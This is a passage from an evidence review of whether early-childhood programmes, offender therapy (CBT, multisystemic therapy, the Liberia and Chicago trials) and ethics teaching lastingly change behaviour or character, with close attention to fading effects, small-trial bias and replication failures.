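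McCabe and colleagues argue that the programme did work at age 31 for those whose social skills it had improved. They split its effect into two paths. The first runs through better social skills in childhood, and along it the programme raised the odds of never being convicted of any crime by 17% (an odds ratio of 1.17). The other, "direct" path covers everything the programme did by other routes, and had an odds ratio of 0.80. Multiplying the two gives about 0.94, or almost no overall effect.

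Fast Track may have helped people by improving their social skills and harmed them in some other way, but it is at least as likely that the calculation overstates the benefit of social skills. The researchers randomised which children received the programme, but not which children's social skills improved. Children who pick up social skills easily may have calmer homes or easier temperaments, which would have kept them out of trouble anyway. McCabe and colleagues adjusted for many differences that existed before the programme began, but only for those they had measured.

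Results for the next generation are more hopeful. When participants were 34, Gorla and colleagues surveyed 374 who had become parents. In the control group, people whose own parents had been violent towards each other were harsher with their children, and those children had more emotional and behavioural difficulties. This chain of associations was not statistically significant in the treated group. However, the parents reported both their own conduct and their children's difficulties. McCabe and colleagues had also found no significant difference between the groups in spanking or partner violence when participants were 31.

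### Why an effect might last

A few hours a week in a programme at age seven could affect behaviour at 30 partly because early skills help children develop later ones. A boy who learns to ask for the ball instead of grabbing it gets invited to play again, and every game gives him more practice. He is then less likely to befriend the boys nobody else will play with, who might have drawn him into theft at 14. *How Does the Fast Track Intervention Prevent Adverse Outcomes in Young Adulthood* attributes about a third of the programme's effect on crime up to age 20 to better social skills and self-control. The other two thirds need another explanation, and the estimate, like the later analysis, depends on skills that were not randomly assigned.

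Another possible approach is to train parents. A course ends after some months, but a father who has stopped hitting his son may refrain for the next ten years, and treat a younger daughter the same way. The child then learns from the father's behaviour every day, at no cost to the programme.

The effect on crime may also last because the programme keeps the child out of trouble at a risky age. A girl who is not arrested at 16 keeps a clean record, finds work more easily and has more to lose at 20, so she may commit fewer crimes even if her character has not changed. Long-lasting effects on crime are therefore weaker evidence of a changed disposition than they appear, and the trials seldom measured anything that would show whether participants had become kinder or just had better circumstances.

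### Why effects fade

Reviews that report both early and later results usually find smaller effects later. Trubey, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of Mental Health and Wellbeing Interventions for Children and Young People*, pooled trials of programmes for children in foster or residential care, most of which trained carers, the children or both. Valdebenito, Eisner and colleagues (2018), in *School-based interventions for reducing disciplinary school exclusion*, pooled trials of programmes meant to prevent suspension or expulsion. In the table, a minus sign means fewer problems.

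| Programme | Outcome | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| School social and emotional lessons (Durlak and colleagues) | Conduct problems | d = −0.22 | d = −0.14 |
| Children in care (Trubey and colleagues) | All problem behaviour | d = −0.15 | d = −0.07, not significant |
| Preventing school exclusion (Valdebenito and colleagues) | Exclusions | Significant reduction | About half as large, not significant |
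| Fast Track (McCabe and colleagues) | Any of the problems listed above | 59% against 69% at 25 | 44% against 43% at 31 |

Only the Fast Track row is based on the same people throughout. Of the 44 trials that Trubey and colleagues found, 26 measured outcomes only in the first six months and 15 only after that. Only three did both, so the early and later estimates come mostly from different programmes and children. The later estimate is also very uncertain, with an interval from −0.38 to 0.25, so the early effect may have disappeared, held steady or grown. One programme in the review, Fostering Healthy Futures, was measured at both points. It improved children's quality of life by 0.42 standard deviations at the end of the programme, but six months later the groups no longer differed.

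The school lessons have a similar problem, since only 33 of the 213 programmes reported results six months or more after the lessons ended. Whether a child is excluded also depends on the head teacher as well as the child. Valdebenito and colleagues cite research in which 48% of short suspensions were for minor disorder. A school that has just adopted a programme may try harder to avoid excluding pupils for a term, and then return to its usual practice.

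*Sustained, fade-out or sleeper effects?* (van Aar, Leijten and colleagues, 2017) pooled 40 trials of parenting programmes for disruptive children and found that, on average, the children kept their gains but made no further ones in the three years after the programme. This is what we would expect if parents kept using what they had learned. The effects shrank after some programmes and grew after others, so the average is a poor guide to what a particular family can expect.

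When effects fade, the untreated children have often caught up, rather than the treated children getting worse. Most five-year-olds who can't wait their turn learn to do so by eight without any course, and most aggressive young men calm down in their thirties. In Fast Track, the treated group had fewer problems at 31 than at 25, but the control group improved faster.

A child may also lose a skill because nothing in daily life rewards it. Suppose a boy learns in a training group to walk away from insults, but the older boys on his street treat anyone who walks away as an easy target. He will probably, and sensibly, go back to fighting. Part of the early gain may also have come from biased ratings, and that part would disappear when a new teacher rates the child two years later.

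### Effects that seem to return

In some well-known trials, an early effect faded but a benefit appeared in adulthood. The Perry children's IQ scores rose sharply in preschool, but by about age eight they were no higher than the comparison children's. An evaluator who stopped at that age would have called the programme a failure, because the difference in arrests became clear only years later.

The gain that faded was in IQ and the later benefit was a fall in crime, so it is misleading to call this the return of a lost effect. The preschool may have improved the children's conduct all along, while the researchers were mainly watching their test scores. If so, a programme can succeed on one outcome even when it fails on the one that everyone measures. An effect on crime also cannot appear until the children are old enough to commit crimes.

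Elmira is a stronger case, because the effect on the same outcome disappeared and then came back. Euser, Alink and colleagues (2015), in *A gloomy picture*, note that the nurse-visited group had 80% fewer cases of child maltreatment during the visits, but that this advantage vanished in the two years after the visits ended. Yet Robling and colleagues report that, by the time the children were 15, nurse-visited families had averaged 0.29 verified reports of maltreatment by the mother, compared with 0.54 in the comparison families. Perhaps the mothers' lives improved slowly, as they found work and had fewer children in quick succession. Or perhaps the early figures depended on too few families to show whether the effect really faded and recovered. In the Bucharest trial, too, foster care had almost no effect on aggression and rule-breaking until adolescence.

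Late effects are a reason to keep following children whose early results disappoint, but not a good reason to assume that a failed programme will eventually work. A long study checks dozens of outcomes at several ages, and a few will look good by luck. Fast Track showed the opposite pattern, with good results at ages 20 and 25 and almost none at 31.

### From a small trial to a large programme

Perry treated 58 children, Abecedarian about the same number and Montreal 69. Small trials can detect only large effects, so when one shows a benefit, its estimate of the effect is usually too high. If researchers test ten modestly effective programmes on 60 children each, most of the trials will show no clear effect and attract little notice, while the luckiest will show a large effect and become famous.

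Programmes to prevent child abuse show the same pattern. Euser and colleagues combined 27 samples from randomised trials of 20 programmes, covering 4,883 families, and found an average effect on maltreatment of d = 0.13. The effect disappeared when they applied trim-and-fill, which estimates how many small, unsuccessful studies are missing from the published record and adds them back. Effects were also larger in smaller samples, as one would expect if small studies that found no benefit had gone unpublished.

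The review also found that programmes that trained parents did better than those that only supported them, and that programmes of 16 to 30 sessions did better than shorter or longer ones. Families that had already maltreated a child benefited more than families that were only at risk of doing so. These comparisons were not randomised, so they only suggest what might work. The twin studies suggest that a home that is better in every respect makes a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, so a few dozen visits would probably have a much smaller effect.

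South Carolina has provided the best test at scale of the Nurse-Family Partnership, a well-known programme of nurse visits to mothers. J-PAL's *Randomized Evaluation of the Nurse Family Partnership in South Carolina* reports that the state roughly doubled the programme, from 500–600 new mothers a year to about 1,200, and randomly assigned 5,670 low-income women to nurse visits or usual care. Among the women assigned to nurse visits, 26.9% had a bad birth outcome, such as a premature or very small baby, compared with 26.1% of those assigned to usual care. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Study* (2025) reports that the visits did not reduce adverse outcomes in early childhood either. Results on crime will take many more years.

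A common explanation for such disappointments, that large programmes water down the original, doesn't fit well here. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *South Carolina Nurse-Family Partnership Study* reports a median of nine visits during pregnancy, the same as the Elmira average, and a typical visit lasted 65 minutes. In England the mothers received more visits than in Elmira. However, the South Carolina agencies hired new nurses for the expansion, who may have been less skilled or less committed than the few Olds's team had supervised, and a count of visits would not show that difference.

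Another explanation is that ordinary care has improved since 1978, so nurses have less to add. This is plausible in England, where mothers in both groups saw a midwife about eleven times and could call on the public health nurses who visit all new families. It is less convincing in South Carolina, where fewer than 2% of the women received visits from any other federally funded nurse programme. The remaining possibility is that the early trials overestimated the effect. This now seems the most likely explanation for the results on births and early childhood. Nobody can tell whether the early trials also overestimated the effect on crime until the children in the larger trials are older.

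The United States has funded home visiting nationally since 2010, and observers read the results very differently. An official trial followed 4,226 families in 12 states until the children were in kindergarten. AONL's *HRSA study*, a notice from an association of nurse leaders, reports lasting benefits: better family finances, less conflict and violence at home, better mental health among mothers and warmer interactions between parents and children. Child Welfare Monitor's *Home visiting more hype than hope* (2025) argues that Congress created the programme on little evidence and has kept funding it. Even the AONL notice lists no improvement in the children's own behaviour.

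## Therapy and rehabilitation for people who offend

The usual treatment for people convicted of violence or theft is some form of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). Psychologists first used it for depression and anxiety. Its premise is that people often act on quick, mistaken thoughts, which they can learn to notice and correct. It suits prisons and schools because it is short, it works in groups, and people with no training in psychology can lead it from a manual.

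### What the therapy trains

Suppose a teacher tells a sixteen-year-old to stop talking so the class can begin. On his street, a boy who backs down in public becomes an easy target, so he has learned to push back at once. If he does that in class, he gets suspended. *Thinking, Fast and Slow?* (Heller, Shah and colleagues, 2015) describes two Chicago programmes for boys like him, and the programmes' exercises show how the therapy works.

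He starts by learning to notice the trigger, such as a hot face or the thought "he's making a fool of me". In Chicago's juvenile detention centre, boys had to write a "thinking report" each time staff sent them to their cells for misbehaving. Next he learns to delay his response for a few seconds with slow breathing or muscle relaxation, and to use that time to question his first interpretation. In one exercise, he describes only what an outside observer would have seen, which in this case is a teacher asking for quiet. Finally he rehearses another response, for instance by acting out a quarrel over an unpaid $10 debt and then discussing with the group how it could have gone better.

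The first exercise in one of the programmes teaches most of this in a few minutes. The counsellor puts the boys in pairs, gives one boy in each pair a ball, and tells the other to get it from him within 30 seconds. Almost all of them try to take it by force. The counsellor then points out that nobody asked for the ball, and the boys who were holding one usually say they would have handed it over.

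None of these steps requires the boy to care more about anyone else. The counsellors don't tell boys never to fight, because on some streets a boy who won't fight is in danger. They report that a few boys stand up to challenges more often after the course. If a disposition is how much weight a person gives to his own and other people's interests, this kind of therapy mostly leaves that weighting unchanged and makes him more likely to consider those interests before he acts. That should help a boy who hits people in a temper and regrets it much more than one who plans his robberies.

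### Trials in prison

The meta-analysis by Beaudry and colleagues is the best test of psychological treatment in prison. Its 29 randomised trials enrolled 9,443 people, about 86% of them male, in seven countries. The treatments ranged from a single restorative justice meeting to a year in a therapeutic community, where prisoners live together and treatment is part of daily life.

At the odds ratio of 0.72 found over all 29 trials, treatment would lower a 40% reoffending rate to about 32%. At the 0.87 found in the 14 larger trials, which treated at least 50 people each, it would lower the rate only to about 37%, so more than half of the benefit disappears without the small trials. The confidence interval for the larger trials corresponds to a rate between 31% and 43%, and at the upper end treatment would slightly increase reoffending.

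Small trials can exaggerate a benefit even if every researcher is honest. If a prison course has no effect and 40% of the prisoners usually reoffend, about one in four trials with 30 treated and 30 untreated men will, by luck, show a reoffending rate at least ten percentage points lower among the treated men. With 500 men in each group, fewer than one trial in a thousand will. A team that has spent years following 1,000 prisoners will probably publish whatever it finds. A psychologist who treated 30 men and saw no benefit may never write it up, and a journal may not want the paper. The published small trials will then show a benefit, on average, even though the course has no effect.

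Beaudry and colleagues found signs of this. Smaller trials tended to report larger benefits, and a trim-and-fill correction for missing studies added seven studies and moved the odds ratio to 0.86. Keeping only trials that treated at least 100 people gave 0.90. Neither result was statistically significant. Small programmes may instead really be better because their inventors run them with great care. Either way, the larger trials are the better guide for a prison service that wants to treat thousands of people, because it can't rely on inventors to run its programmes. A small benefit still seems more likely than none. When the reviewers weighted each trial only by its precision, which favours large trials, the odds ratio was 0.81 and statistically significant, though this method does not correct for missing studies.

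For CBT on its own, the larger trials gave an estimated odds ratio of 1.00, meaning no effect, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.44. Only one of the six trials found a significant reduction in reoffending. Earlier reviews had reported that CBT reduced reoffending by 20–30%, which would lower a 40% rate to 28–32%, and prison services adopted it widely. Those reviews included non-randomised studies, in which the treated prisoners may have been more willing to change from the start. One influential review, from 2007, also included programmes outside prison, where treatment may work better.

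The choice of comparison group may matter too. The odds ratio was 0.74 in trials that compared treatment with a waiting list and 0.97 in trials that compared it with a prison's usual services. The difference could be due to chance, but we would also expect it if usual prison services already provide some of the benefit of a new course.

The best results came from therapeutic communities, with an odds ratio of 0.64, but only two of the larger trials tested them. Both offered help after release. In one, 42% of the treated men who used this help returned to prison, compared with 86% of those who did not. The men chose whether to use it, so much of that gap may exist because those who did were already more determined to stay out of prison.

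Therapy improves prisoners' mental health more than it reduces reoffending. *Outcomes of Psychological Therapies for Prisoners With Mental Health Problems* (Yoon, Slade and Fazel, 2017) combined 37 trials and found an effect of 0.50 standard deviations on mental health. The odds ratio of 0.87 for reoffending equals an effect of only 0.08 on roughly the same scale, after multiplying its natural logarithm by 0.55. Beaudry and colleagues suggest that treatments designed for mental illness do not address the problems people face on release, such as having no home, job or money.

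### Becoming a Man

CBT has done better with teenagers in Chicago, at least for a time. In Becoming a Man, which the charity Youth Guidance runs in schools, boys skip a lesson once a week to meet a counsellor in a group of about eight. Heller and colleagues tested it twice in poor neighbourhoods with a lot of violent crime. The first trial, in 2009–10, included 2,740 boys. About half of those offered a place came to at least one session, and they attended 13 on average. Among these boys, the programme reduced arrests for violent crime by 45% while it ran. The second trial tested a two-year course with 2,064 boys and found a 50% reduction by the second year.

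The effect on arrests in the first trial did not last beyond the programme. The boys' graduation rate rose by 6 to 9 percentage points, but a lasting effect on arrests would have mattered more to potential victims. Heller and colleagues had no later arrest data for the second trial when they wrote.

Two further trials were less successful. One had mixed results, and in the other, participants did no better than the comparison group and possibly worse. University of Chicago Crime Lab's *Preventing Youth Violence* (2018) covers all four trials, with 9,804 young people. Pooling them gives a 19% to 37% reduction in violent-crime arrests, depending on when researchers count the arrests, and only the larger figure is statistically significant. The two successful trials appeared in a leading economics journal and the other two in the Crime Lab's report to a funder, so even though the trials were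 large, someone who read only the journal article would get too favourable a picture.

Nobody has explained why the results differ so much. The least successful trial ran at the same time as the second successful one, but its schools were in neighbourhoods with less crime and may have been better organised. Teaching boys to pause before a fight may help less where fights are rare. The researchers considered differences in the schools, the students and the way counsellors delivered the course, but their data supported none of these explanations.

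There is also disagreement about what the programme changes in a boy. *Promoting Positive Youth Development with Adolescent Boys in UK Schools*, an evaluation of a British version, sets out a theory, which Youth Guidance helped to write, that boys behave better because they internalise six values, including integrity, accountability and respect for womanhood. The Chicago researchers think the boys mainly learn to slow down.

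They tested their idea on some of the boys in the second trial. Each boy received $10 and heard over a walkie-talkie that an unseen partner, who did not really exist, was taking $6 of it. He could then take money back from the partner. Boys in the comparison group decided in about 1.1 seconds. Those who had been through Becoming a Man spent about 86% longer deciding but took just as much money, which is hard to reconcile with a general gain in kindness. The result is also weak evidence for explaining a large fall in violent arrests, because the extra thinking lasted only about a second and a survey of boys in the same trial found no clear change in how automatically they said they reacted.

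Heller and colleagues also report a trial in Chicago's juvenile detention centre, where the average boy had eight previous arrests. Half of the centre's units had introduced daily CBT, rewards for good behaviour and higher educational requirements for staff. Researchers assigned boys to units by lottery, but staff often had to place them elsewhere, so being assigned to a reformed unit raised a boy's chance of entering one by only 25 percentage points. Within 18 months of release, boys assigned to reformed units were about 4 points less likely to have returned. If the whole difference came from the extra quarter who entered those units, their rate of return fell by 4 / 0.25 = 16 points, from about 76% to 60%. That is far better than the average for CBT in prisons, but the reforms came as a package, so nobody can tell how much of the result was due to the therapy.

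### Making the effect last

If the effect of therapy fades because people stop practising, more practice should preserve it. A newer Chicago programme, Choose to Change, gives each young person a mentor for about eight hours a week over six months. The mentor also attends the group CBT sessions and helps the young person use the lessons outside them. *Longer-term Impacts of a Youth Behavioral Science Intervention* (Abdul-Razzak, Domash and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of the programme with 2,074 young people, 35% of whom had already been arrested. Those offered a place were 6.3 percentage points (18%) less likely to be arrested within two years of the trial's start, and 5 points (12%) less likely within four.

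The researchers describe this as a sustained change in behaviour. They note that police stopped both groups equally often, so the treated group had probably not just become better at avoiding officers. But the measure is cumulative, so someone arrested in the first year still counts as arrested in the fourth. The percentages imply that the share of the comparison group with an arrest rose from about 35% at two years to 42% at four, while the treated group's rose from about 29% to 37%. The treated group therefore had at least as many first arrests in those last two years as the comparison group. The programme may have had its whole effect early, by getting some teenagers through the most dangerous years without an arrest. That would still be useful, but it would not show that they had become lastingly less inclined to offend.

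Total arrests, which the researchers had chosen in advance as their main measure of crime, did not fall significantly. This may be because the programme kept some people from being arrested at all but did little to reduce arrests among those who were arrested repeatedly.

### Therapy and cash in Liberia

The strongest evidence that CBT can have a lasting effect comes from Monrovia, the capital of Liberia. *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Reduces Crime and Violence over Ten Years* (Blattman, Chaskel and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 999 men, with an average age of 25, many of whom lived by selling drugs, picking pockets or robbing people. A lottery gave about half of them eight weeks of therapy in groups of 20, which met three times a week for three or four hours. Counsellors, most of whom had themselves been criminals or fighters in the civil war, visited the men on the days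 between. They taught the men to control their anger, plan ahead, and dress and act like ordinary members of society, and gave them practical tasks that became harder over time. After the therapy, a second lottery gave half of all the men $200 to spend as they liked.

The researchers combined drug selling, theft, fighting, carrying weapons, arrests, aggression and abuse of partners into one score. The table shows how each group's score differed from that of men who received neither therapy nor the grant. A minus sign means less antisocial behaviour.

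| Treatment | After one month | After one year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy only | −0.25 | −0.08 | −0.20 |
| Cash only | −0.08 | +0.13 | −0.08 |
| Therapy and cash | −0.31 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The combined treatment had a significant effect at every follow-up. A decade later, men who had received it reported about half as many thefts and robberies as the comparison group. Before the ten-year survey, the researchers asked scholars who knew the earlier results to predict the outcome. On average, the scholars predicted an effect about a third as large as the one measured after one year.

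The results for therapy alone are harder to interpret. The effect seemed to fade within a year and then return by the ten-year follow-up. According to the paper's abstract, the ten-year effect was significantly greater than the one-year effect, but in the paper's own comparison, chance could easily explain the difference. The ten-year effect itself just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The one-year estimate may have been too low, in which case the effect never faded.

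The effect lasted much longer than the money. Most men used the grant to start a small trading business, and most of these businesses had failed within a year. Blattman and colleagues suggest that the money paid for food, rent and decent clothes for a few months, which gave the men time to practise living as the therapy had taught them.

Nearly all of the benefit went to the quarter of the men who were the most violent and criminal at the start. Their scores fell by 0.91 standard deviations with therapy and by 1.25 with therapy and cash, while the other men's scores barely changed. This contradicts the common belief that the worst offenders are beyond help, though the estimate for each group is less certain because it is based on fewer men than the full trial.

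All these results rely on the men's own accounts, because Liberia had no usable crime records. After one year, Liberian researchers spent several days with each of 240 men, won their trust and compared what they learned with the survey answers. The men had slightly under-reported stealing, gambling, drug use and homelessness, but treated men did not under-report noticeably more than the others. Nobody repeated this check at ten years. By then 103 of the men had died, so official records might also have shown whether the men were safer. Neither treatment reduced deaths.

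The men who received both therapy and cash were more patient, as measured partly by games for real money, and had better mental health. The therapists had worked hard on the men's values and sense of identity, but the researchers found no significant change in either, or in how the men treated their wives and girlfriends. As in Chicago, the therapy seems to have improved foresight more than concern for others. Still, if a man steals half as often, his neighbours benefit equally whether he does so out of foresight or sympathy.

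### READI Chicago

*Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of READI Chicago, which combined CBT with an 18-month subsidised job for men at extreme risk of shooting someone or being shot. The 2,456 men in the trial had been arrested more than 17 times on average, and 35% had already been shot. Just over half of those offered a place started the programme.

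After 20 months, the programme had not significantly changed the main outcome, an average of three measures of serious violence. Participants had 65% fewer arrests for shootings and homicides, one of the three measures. If the programme had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance about 5% of the time, or 13% after correcting for the fact that the researchers tested three measures and any one might look good by chance. The reduction was 2.2 arrests per 100 participants, or about 15 arrests in all, so it depends on very few events. Participants also had 11% more arrests for other serious violence, though this could easily be chance.

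The results were better for men whom local outreach workers had recommended. Their arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79%, and they were 43% less likely to be victims. The outreach workers often left out men they thought were not ready to change. Programmes may therefore succeed partly by choosing people who are ready, in which case they would do less for everyone else. Even among the men the outreach workers chose, violence fell only in those whom a computer model had also rated as most dangerous, and the benefit in Liberia was likewise concentrated among the highest-risk participants.

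### Multisystemic therapy

Multisystemic therapy treats a young offender mainly through his family. For three to five months a therapist visits the home, often several times a week, and is on call at other hours. The therapist helps the parents agree on rules and enforce them, work with the school, and keep their child away from friends who get him into trouble.

The early American results for multisystemic therapy were among the best in the field. *Multisystemic treatment of serious juvenile offenders* (Borduin, Mann and colleagues, 1995) compared it with individual therapy for 176 young people in Missouri. Four years later, 26% of those assigned to multisystemic therapy had been arrested again, compared with 71% of those assigned to individual therapy. After about 22 years, 35% of the multisystemic therapy group had been arrested for a serious crime, compared with 55% of the other group.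 Developers of the treatment ran these studies.

The English START trial was larger and independent of the therapy's developers. Fonagy, Butler and colleagues (2018, *Multisystemic therapy versus management as usual in the treatment of adolescent antisocial behaviour*) assigned 684 families to the therapy or to the usual services. After 18 months, 13% of the young people in the therapy group and 11% in the usual-care group were living in care, custody or another placement away from home. The therapy did not delay the next offence either. At five years, slightly more than half of each group had offended.

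Families in England who did not get the therapy still got a lot of help from social workers, youth offending teams and mental health services. In the American trials, the alternative was often much weaker. Littell, Pigott and colleagues reviewed the trials in 2021 and found that the therapy reduced placements away from home in the United States but not in other countries. This may be because the therapy is about as good as decent ordinary services and better than poor ones. A simpler explanation could also be right: the therapy's developers get better results than others do, because they supervise the work more closely or judge it less strictly. The trials cannot separate these explanations, because the developers also ran most of the trials with a weak alternative.

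### People with psychopathic traits

Psychologists usually measure psychopathy with a checklist by the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare. An assessor interviews the person, reads their file and scores 20 items, such as glibness, lack of remorse, habitual lying and impulsiveness, from 0 to 2. In North America, a total of 30 or more usually counts as psychopathy. High-scoring offenders commit more violence than others, and many clinicians have long believed that no treatment works on them. The most famous evidence for this belief is a Canadian study in which psychopathic patients treated in an unusual therapeutic community went on to commit more violent crimes than similar men who had simply gone to prison.

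We can learn little about modern treatment from that study, and the rest of the evidence for the belief is weak. *Does treatment really make psychopaths worse?* (D'Silva, Duggan and McCarthy, 2004) found too few adequately designed studies to say whether treatment helped, harmed or did nothing. People were often called untreatable when nobody had properly tested a treatment.

The most encouraging results come from the Mendota Juvenile Treatment Center in Wisconsin, which takes violent boys whom ordinary youth prisons can't manage. Such boys tend to answer punishment with defiance, which brings harsher punishment, until they have nothing left to lose. Mendota's staff try to break this cycle with intensive therapy and frequent rewards, so that a boy who behaves well today has more privileges tomorrow. *Treatment Response of Adolescent Offenders With Psychopathy Features* (Caldwell, Skeem and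 colleagues, 2006) compared 56 boys treated there with 85 in ordinary institutions, all with high scores on a youth version of the psychopathy checklist. In the two years after release, the boys from ordinary institutions were more than twice as likely to commit a violent offence. The researchers did not assign the boys at random. They adjusted for known differences between the groups, but there may have been others.

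Studies of younger children help to distinguish changes in behaviour from changes in character. *Treatment of childhood disruptive behavior disorders and callous-unemotional traits* (Perlstein, Fair and colleagues, 2023) pooled 60 studies of treatment for aggressive and defiant children. Those with callous-unemotional traits (little guilt, little empathy) improved their behaviour as much as the others, but they behaved worse both before and after treatment. Treatment hardly changed the traits themselves (an average effect of 0.09 standard deviations, not statistically significant). Treatments that included training for parents had a slightly larger effect on the traits, at 0.21.

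People with psychopathic traits can learn to behave less violently, but the lack of concern for others that makes them dangerous changes little or not at all. A boy at Mendota may stay out of fights because he wants tomorrow's privileges. The other boys on his ward are better off as a result, but they have little protection once he has more to gain by fighting.

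## Teaching moral reasons, empathy and compassion

Therapy for offenders mostly teaches them to stop and think, and seldom makes them care more about others. Ethics classes, religious teaching and compassion courses are meant to change what people care about. Philosophers since antiquity have hoped that someone who understands why an act is wrong will be less inclined to do it. Some developers now train language models on ethical reasons with a similar hope.

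For a long time there was little evidence on whether ethics classes change students' behavior, because researchers usually tested what students thought after a course rather than what they did. Schwitzgebel (2013), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, found only four usable studies of behavior, two on honesty in the laboratory and two on donations to student charities. Together they suggested that the classes had no effect, but four studies are too few to settle the question.

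### Ethics classes and what students eat

Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, then tested the question on his own campus. For *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020), half of the discussion groups in four large philosophy courses read a ten-page article by James Rachels, which argues that enjoying the taste of meat does not justify the suffering of animals on factory farms. They discussed it for 50 minutes and received a link to an optional video. The other half did the same with an article on giving to charity. People disagree about whether eating meat is wrong, but students choose food every day, and the campus card system records what they buy. Cokelet and Singer expected the students who read about meat to buy less of it afterwards, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change.

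About a week later, 43% of the students who had studied meat ethics agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. The first group also bought less meat. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer repeated the experiment in 2019 and showed the video to only half of the groups (*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, 2023). The table gives the share of purchases of $4.99 or more that contained meat.

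| Students | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, studied meat | 52% | 45% |
| 2017, studied charity | 52% | 52% |
| 2019, studied meat and saw the film | 51% | 37% |
| 2019, studied meat without the film | 50% | 47% |
| 2019, not in the courses | 52% | 53% |

Hardly anyone became a vegetarian. In 2017 the researchers found one student who had bought meat before the class and only vegetarian food after it. Most of the change came from many students buying meat a little less often. This lasted at least several weeks, and the records don't go further.

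The result has weaknesses. The researchers could not assign students strictly at random, and they had purchase records for only 495 students in the first experiment and 113 in the second. In 2017 they also gave every student a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant. About 10% of those who used it in each group chose a meal without meat, but only a third of the students used the voucher, so the researchers could have missed a small effect. The psychologist Nina Strohminger told Scientific American that some unknown difference between the groups might explain the change, and that if the change was real, another nudge might reverse it.

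Schwitzgebel suspected that the students had copied their teaching assistants, because all the assistants who taught the meat classes in 2017 were vegetarians. The second experiment counts against this, where meat purchases of all sizes fell from 30% to 23% among students with vegetarian assistants and from 28% to 23% among those whose assistants ate meat.

The evidence conflicts on how long the effect lasts. Andrew Jalil and colleagues gave economics students at Occidental College, also in California, a talk on how meat affects the climate and health. According to Schwitzgebel and colleagues, the share of meals with meat fell from about 58% to 54%, then almost returned to its old level by the end of the academic year. But *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption Across Two Universities* (Hankins, Balhatchet and colleagues, 2025) cites a later paper by Jalil's team that found a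 fall of 5.6 percentage points lasting three years. The later paper used more data and is probably the better guide. However, the students had also heard that eating less meat was good for their health, so moral reasons may explain only part of the fall.

Most attempts to talk people out of eating meat have achieved less. *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem* (Green, Smith and Mathur, 2025) pooled 41 randomised studies with about 87,000 participants, all of which measured consumption at least a day after the treatment began. The average effect was 0.07 standard deviations, and the effect of appeals to animal welfare was 0.03. Correcting for unpublished failures reduced the overall average to 0.01. The falls at Riverside were roughly 0.14 and 0.20 standard deviations. A class with a teacher and a discussion may work better than a leaflet, or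 the Riverside figures may be partly due to chance.

Studies with weaker methods report larger effects. When Green and colleagues added 22 studies that fell short of their standards, the average effect rose to 0.20. Hankins and colleagues report a trial with 39 people in which 73% of those who had watched a film about farming and the environment spent a voucher on a meatless meal, compared with 29% of those who had watched a film about renewable energy. That effect is very large, but it concerns only one meal per person.

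### Professors of ethics

An hour of moral argument may change what students buy, but professional ethicists, who make a career of it, seem to behave no better than other philosophers. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Behavior of Ethicists*, compared the two groups on 17 measures. They looked up who had voted and who had paid conference fees, listened for slammed doors at conferences, counted the cups people left behind, and sent professors emails that seemed to come from students. On average, ethicists broke the norm in question 30.1% of the time and other philosophers 31.0%. Ethics books were more likely to be missing from libraries than other philosophy books (8.5% against 5.7% of those off the shelf), though nobody knows whether ethicists took them.

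Ethicists differed from other professors more in their opinions about eating meat than in how many reported eating it. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other fields. Sixty per cent of the ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the professors outside philosophy.

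This is a comparison rather than an experiment, so it can't show how studying ethics affected anyone. Perhaps people who find it hard to behave well are drawn to ethics, and studying it brings them up to the average. Or perhaps ethicists and other philosophers all changed as undergraduates, when the arguments were new to them. Most of the measures concern courtesy and small duties, and one research team collected all of them. Still, the results make it unlikely that expertise in moral reasoning makes people much better behaved in ordinary life.

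The survey also showed that people's accounts of their own conduct can be very unreliable. Professors who claimed to answer at least 98% of students' emails answered 64.3% of the ones the researchers sent, according to BioEdge (2025). The average for all the professors was about 60%, so the claim barely predicted how often they replied. Some of the messages may have gone to spam folders, but that would not explain why these professors did hardly better than the rest.

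Moral teaching tends to increase the pressure to give a virtuous answer, and Mathur, Peacock and colleagues (2021) designed the trials in *Effectiveness of a Theory-Informed Documentary to Reduce Consumption of Meat* to reduce that pressure. The documentary made viewers more likely to say they intended to eat less meat, but it did not reduce how much they later reported eating.

### Reminders

People may know what is right but not have it in mind when they are tempted, in which case a reminder should be enough. The best-known evidence for this was an experiment by Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely, published in 2008. Students had four minutes to find numbers that add up to 10 in a set of grids, and two of them, chosen by lot, would receive $10 for each grid they said they had solved. Some could tear out and keep the page with their work, so nobody could check their claims. Of these, students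 who had just tried to recall ten books from school claimed an average of 4.22 grids. Those who had tried to recall the Ten Commandments claimed 2.77, which was 0.48 standard deviations lower and no more than students who had no chance to cheat. Policy advice for President Obama later included the finding.

Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, repeated the experiment using a plan that the original researchers had approved. The main analysis covered 4,674 students at 19 laboratories. Students who recalled the Commandments claimed 0.11 *more* grids than those who recalled books. The standardized effect was −0.04, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.04, which rules out an effect close to the original one. The reminder worked no better in laboratories with more religious students.

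But the students in the replication hardly cheated, so there was little cheating for a reminder to prevent. Among those who had recalled books, the students who could cheat claimed only 0.15 more grids than those who couldn't, compared with 1.16 in the original experiment. The replication removes the main reason for believing in such reminders, but it is a poor test of whether a reminder would stop someone who was about to steal.

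### Training empathy and compassion

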